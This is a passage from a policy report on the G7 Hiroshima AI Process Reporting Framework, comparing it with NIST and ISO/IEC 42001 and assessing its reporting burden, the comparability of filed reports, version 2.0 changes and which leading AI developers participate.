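| 5. Identifying AI and its output | No specific item on marking output | No specific control on marking output |
| 6. Research on safety and society | Very little | Very little |
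| 7. Spreading benefits and understanding | Very little | Very little |

NIST and ISO match the reporting framework best on governance. A company that has documented who is responsible for AI risk under either one has most of what it needs for question 21. The match is poor on the last three themes because they are largely about what a company does for the public, while NIST and ISO mainly help it run its own systems responsibly. For example, NIST has an item on examining a system's potential benefits, but nothing that corresponds to question 30, on teaching people about AI.

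Similar terms can also refer to different things. ISO's control on "data provenance" concerns the origin of the data used in an AI system, while "content provenance" in the Hiroshima questionnaire means marking what the system produces, for instance with a watermark. NIST covers content provenance in its separate guidance on generative AI, so a company that uses only the main NIST framework would have little to reuse for question 27.

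On thresholds, the NIST framework is in some ways closer to the Seoul commitments than the OECD framework is. Under "map", an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances (how much risk it will accept). Under "measure", it shows that a system's remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance. Under "manage", it decides whether development or deployment should go ahead. But the organisation sets its own tolerance and can keep it private.

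### Is there an official mapping to the questionnaire?

There does not seem to be a mapping between NIST's framework and either the Hiroshima Code of Conduct or the Reporting Framework. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists mappings to several ISO standards and to guidance from Singapore, South Korea and Japan, but none to either Hiroshima document. Outsiders can submit mappings, which NIST reviews before posting, so the OECD or a company that has completed the paperwork for both frameworks could submit one.

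The official document that comes closest to a comparison is the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which advises companies on finding and dealing with harm their AI might cause. A table lists related provisions in other frameworks for each step. For identifying harm, for example, it lists principles 1, 2, 6 and 7 of the Hiroshima Code of Conduct alongside NIST's "map" function and the ISO clauses on risk assessment. The OECD warns that the table is "not an equivalency framework". The table gives the numbers of the Code's principles, but not those of the Reporting Framework's questions.

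Each section of the questionnaire names the actions of the Code that it covers, but using those references to fill that gap would give results too crude to use. For example, the section on identifying AI content cites action 7, and the table on identifying harm also includes principle 7, so a question about watermarks would match NIST's items on mapping risks.

Companies' own reports are not much more precise. In its 2025 report, OpenAI says that its general risk principles are "aligned with ISO 27001 and NIST". ISO 27001 covers information security and is a different standard from ISO/IEC 42001, and the phrase doesn't specify which of NIST's many frameworks is meant. OpenAI also lists NIST and ISO among the bodies to whose work it contributes, but this is little evidence of what it follows internally. When asked about standards for risk management, Anthropic refers readers to its Transparency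 Hub and to a separate site with its security certifications.

The tick-boxes in version 2.0 should make these answers clearer. But a company that ticks the ISO box could hold a certificate, follow the standard without one, or borrow only a few ideas from it. No question requires it to say who audited it or which of its products the audit covered.

### A method, a certificate and a self-description

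Staff training shows how the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 differ. NIST's framework is a method, so it only says that staff and partners should receive training in AI risk management. To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company has to show the auditor evidence that its people are competent, such as training records. The certificate covers the management system as a whole. It gives customers some assurance that the company follows its procedures, but does not mean that any particular model is safe.

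In a Hiroshima report, an organization describes its own practices. Anthropic writes in its report that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after, and learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy during their induction. A reader can learn more about what the training covers from this description than from an ISO certificate, but has only Anthropic's word that the training takes place.

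A company could use the training records in its ISO audit file to answer much of question 22, on training, but an auditor would not accept that answer in place of the records.

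## Does the framework reduce reporting work, and can it serve as a common baseline?

Nobody has yet shown that the Hiroshima Reporting Framework saves companies work. A company with good records can complete the form with fairly little work, but it still has to write, approve and update one more document, and no regulator is known to accept that document in place of another. The framework is sensibly structured as a baseline for disclosure, but support for it is uneven. The leading AI developers have been quicker to sign the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice than to file Hiroshima reports.

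### The case for one shared form

Salesforce, a business software company that filed a report in 2025, makes the most direct case for a common baseline. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Goldman (2026), the company's Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, argues that regulatory fragmentation is a primary hurdle to responsible AI adoption. Countries are writing their own rules with different definitions of risk and transparency, which makes compliance harder for companies that sell in several of them. Goldman therefore thinks companies and governments need a common framework and language. Salesforce also contributed to version 2.0 of the reporting framework, so it has a stake in the framework's success.

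The framework saves a company work only if some of the governments it reports to adopt the shared definitions or accept the shared report. Otherwise, a company that faces five national definitions of risk still has to satisfy all five after it files a Hiroshima report. At a University of Tokyo event in November 2025, a representative of the electronics company NEC said it had joined partly because it expected the framework to align with future Japanese policy, according to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026). Japan plans to align its national guidelines with the framework, but Arisa Ema, who organised the event, told companies that a Hiroshima report does not in itself count as compliance with Japan's AI Act.

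The OECD puts more weight on learning. When companies answer the same questions in public, each can see how others test their models or organise their risk committees. In *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a blog post on the OECD's site about the first 20 reports, participants also describe benefits inside their organisations, such as clearer roles and better communication between technical, legal and executive teams. These are good reasons to file a report, but they don't show that the framework reduces a company's reporting work.

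### Collecting the evidence and writing it up

Even when a company can reuse its evidence, it still has to write each document, get it approved and keep it up to date.

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) gives the most useful account of this work. It draws on interviews at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file, usually with the people who had drafted the report. Seven of the 11 were Japanese companies, and the others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Some organisations had mostly rearranged public information, while others had to collect new data internally and prepare more documentation. Several Japanese companies had trouble explaining the process to the departments whose help they needed. None of the three filers with fewer than ten employees gave an interview, so the findings are a poor guide to the burden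 on very small firms.

KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, had one of the easier experiences. Its coordinator replaced "your organization" in each question with the company's name and had ChatGPT draft answers from public sources, which staff then checked and edited. The coordinator told the Tokyo audience that this greatly reduced the work, because the framework mainly requires companies to reorganise what they have already published. If that is right, the evidence took little effort to collect, and better alignment with other frameworks would save KDDI little work. It also means that an outsider could have used the same chatbot to produce much of the first draft, but without the company's confirmation that it was true.

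Microsoft drew on its existing safety framework, annual transparency report and internal standard for responsible AI to write its Hiroshima report, as its staff explain in Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a guide for organisations preparing such reports. Its legal, technical and policy teams still went through several drafts and a rigorous review. The final report was 60 pages, the longest of 2025.

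Other companies at the Tokyo event described work that no mapping between frameworks would remove:

- At Fujitsu, one employee coordinated the research, ethics, quality and security departments and the overseas offices, which had different priorities.
- At ABEJA, a smaller AI company, the person in charge of AI governance struggled to interpret terms such as "tier" and "unreasonable risk". The OECD still uses "unreasonable" in question 1A of version 2.0.
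- Japanese companies have to report in English, which an adviser to the communications ministry called a considerable burden.

Companies repeat much of this work every year because the OECD expects annual updates. In the handbook, Ema and colleagues suggest doing the update alongside a company's year-end review or audit, which should reduce the work.

### Has anyone measured the time or cost?

No published study appears to have measured how many hours a Hiroshima report takes, what it costs, or how much time a company saves by reusing work from another framework. Only estimates exist, such as the OECD's three to four hours for version 2.0. The handbook gives guidance on the number of meetings and the drafting time, but only as a general reference.

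The OECD's estimate is plausible for a small firm where one person knows most of the answers, but it looks low for a large company. If six departments each send one person to a one-hour meeting, the company has spent six hours of staff time before anyone approves a draft.

The research on duplication doesn't measure whether the framework reduces reporting work. Bogen and colleagues say that the OECD must address concerns about cost and duplication if the framework is to reach its full potential, but they give no figures for either. They also heard that the open format of version 1 could put companies off, because deciding what to include took time. CeSIA found that 80% of the version 2.0 questions touch on topics in the EU rules, but that figure measures overlap in topics rather than time saved. Organisations that had already filed told the OECD in 2025 that they wanted stronger alignment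 with national and international initiatives, which suggests that the framework didn't yet fit well with their other reporting.

The optional field for compliance costs in version 2.0 could produce useful data, but a total for all compliance work would not show whether the Hiroshima report had raised or lowered that total. To find out, the OECD could ask a few companies to log their hours on each framework and note which answers they reused and how much they had to rewrite.

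The framework may be most likely to reduce work when suppliers answer customers' questions. Businesses that buy AI products often send suppliers questions about risk, and the handbook describes a Hiroshima report as initial material for such checks. Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer of language models, says in the handbook that its sales teams now have clear, structured material for explaining its governance to clients. If customers accepted the report in place of part of their questionnaires, suppliers could avoid writing many similar answers. But nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, and the handbook warns that closer business relationships require more detailed information.

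### How comparable were the first reports?

A common baseline should let readers compare companies. The most thorough test of whether the framework does this is a January 2026 Brookings Institution study by Bogen and colleagues. They reviewed the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed the framework's designers, companies and civil society groups. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the responses are not representative of the industry. Their review of the reports is stronger evidence because it covers every organisation that had filed.

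The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, with a median of about 18. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages and the one from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea at 14. Length did not reliably indicate substance. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, wrote the second-longest report, at 43 pages, even though it marked several sections as not applicable.

Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused more on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. A customer comparing two suppliers could therefore find that one had described a particular model and the other its company-wide practices.

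About a third of the reports linked extensively to other documents. Some companies used links to add detail, but others used them in place of answers. A linked page can change after the OECD publishes the report, so readers may not be able to tell what the company was reporting at the time. Bogen and colleagues also find it paradoxical that the developers under the most public scrutiny, who could have given the most detail, sometimes gave less and referred readers to documents they had written for other purposes.

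Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave figures such as error rates or benchmark results, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. This was partly because many of the OECD's questions in version 1 took the form "Does your organisation do X?" A company could answer that it had a privacy policy without describing it.

The reports were more useful for describing the industry as a whole. The OECD analysed the first 20 in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). According to its summary, most organisations told users when AI was involved, but mainly larger firms were testing technical markers such as watermarks. Policymakers can use this finding even if the individual reports are too uneven to rank.

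Many participants don't want anyone to rank them. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some attendees objected strongly because they worried that simple scores would discourage companies from filing. The OECD's summary adds that a ranking could penalise honesty. That concern is reasonable, because a company that admits to a gap could score worse than one that hides it behind vague language. But companies with weak practices also benefit if nobody compares reports. And Bogen and colleagues note that the better companies have less to gain from filing if readers can't tell strong practices from weak ones.

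### What version 2.0 fixes

The OECD received 31 reports under version 2.0 between June and September 2026, compared with more than 50 pledges in May. It has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

The new tick-boxes and the guidance for different roles address two of the main complaints about version 1. In its first results on AI agents, the OECD found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Of these, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks, and eight assess the whole system around the model, including the tools and data an agent can access. Under version 1, it would have been much harder to tell whether the other organisations lacked such practices or had just not mentioned them.

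These counts can still hide large differences between the 26 organisations, which range from one with a handful of internal research agents to one with agent features in thousands of product releases. Two organisations could tick the same box for monitoring agents when one has a single engineer reading logs and the other has a large security team. The free-text answers may explain the difference, but readers would then have to compare written descriptions again.

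Companies still don't have to report on particular models or publish test results, and the OECD does not check their answers. Bogen and colleagues wanted companies to say which parts of a report outsiders had audited, who the auditors were and what they found. A tick for independent testing in version 2.0 does not include these details.

Readers may also find it hard to follow a company over time. In late 2025, Ema and colleagues complained that when a company updated its report, earlier versions disappeared from the OECD's site. They proposed an archive, a search function for individual questions and a field for describing what had changed. None of these is among the main changes the OECD announced for version 2.0. The new questions also make it harder to compare a company's 2026 report with its 2025 one, though comparisons should become easier if the OECD keeps the form stable.

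### Which leading developers take part?

| Developer | Hiroshima report by November 2025 | Version 2.0 | Seoul commitments | EU Code, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Pledged in May 2026 | Yes | Signed |
| Anthropic | Yes | No pledge, but new report in October 2026 | Yes | Signed |
| Cohere | No | Pledged in May 2026 | Yes | Signed |
| Google | Yes | No pledge, new report not confirmed | Yes | Signed |
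| Meta | No | No pledge, report not confirmed | Yes | Not signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Pledged in May 2026 | Yes | Signed |
| Mistral AI | No | Pledged in May 2026 | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Pledged, new report in October 2026 | Yes | Signed |
| xAI | No | No pledge, report not confirmed | Yes | Safety and security chapter only |

A pledge does not show that a company has filed, so the version 2.0 column leaves pledges out and may understate participation. The 2025 column is more reliable. By November 2025, five of these nine developers had filed a Hiroshima report, while all nine had made the Seoul commitments and eight had signed at least part of the EU Code. The Hiroshima framework had the lowest participation of the three, even though a company can complete it without setting any risk thresholds.

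One likely reason is that the EU Code and the Seoul commitments offered companies more. Signing the EU Code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the law. The Seoul commitments came with a summit and a great deal of political attention. A company that doesn't submit a Hiroshima report loses little beyond a listing on the OECD's website.

Anthropic published a new report in October 2026, even though it was not on that May's list of pledges. Google's position is less clear. It filed its first report by April 2025, so its next was due by April 2026 under the OECD's annual schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic had also filed by April 2025, and unless they submitted updates in between, each left a gap of about 18 months. The OECD may have been lenient because it was replacing the form in spring 2026, but a baseline needs regular updates from the companies whose models change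 fastest.

Meta is the most notable absence. It was one of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework, but it had not filed by November 2025 and did not pledge to use version 2.0. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's members had filed. Two other members that had not filed, Mistral AI and the software company OpenText, have since pledged to file.

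### Who cannot file, and why others may not bother

Some developers can't take part because of the OECD's rules on where an organisation must be based. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments supported the Hiroshima process through its Friends Group but whose organisations could not submit reports. It was unclear whether the rules excluded organisations from three of the 13, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, because the EU's adherence to the OECD's Recommendation on AI might cover its members.

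This limits the framework's use as a reporting channel for the Seoul commitments. Two of the original Seoul signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are from the United Arab Emirates. A third, Zhipu AI, is from China, which appears to meet none of the OECD's conditions either. The same rule would exclude other Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The OECD could admit organisations from every Friends Group country, as Bogen and colleagues recommend, but Chinese developers would still be excluded because China is not in the group.

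Government encouragement seems to matter a lot among organisations that can file. Nine of the 24 reports in the Brookings study came from Japan, where the process began. Officials there promote the framework, the communications ministry features participants on its website, and researchers have written a handbook in Japanese. ABEJA joined after Ema invited it. None of the reports came from France, but when France held the G7 presidency in 2026, French organisations including RATP, Capgemini, Sopra Steria and Mistral AI pledged to file.

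Companies also hope for commercial benefits. The telecoms company NTT told the Tokyo audience it was getting more inquiries from institutional investors, though it linked these to its public events as well as to the report. Preferred Networks said that reporting through a recognised international framework helped it earn clients' trust. These companies chose to file and agreed to speak about it, so their accounts probably make the benefits look more common than they are.

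Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers could take good Hiroshima reports into account when they award contracts or funding. This would give companies such as Meta a stronger reason to file, but it would also tempt suppliers to make their practices sound better than they are. Buyers would therefore need to check the answers that influenced their decision.
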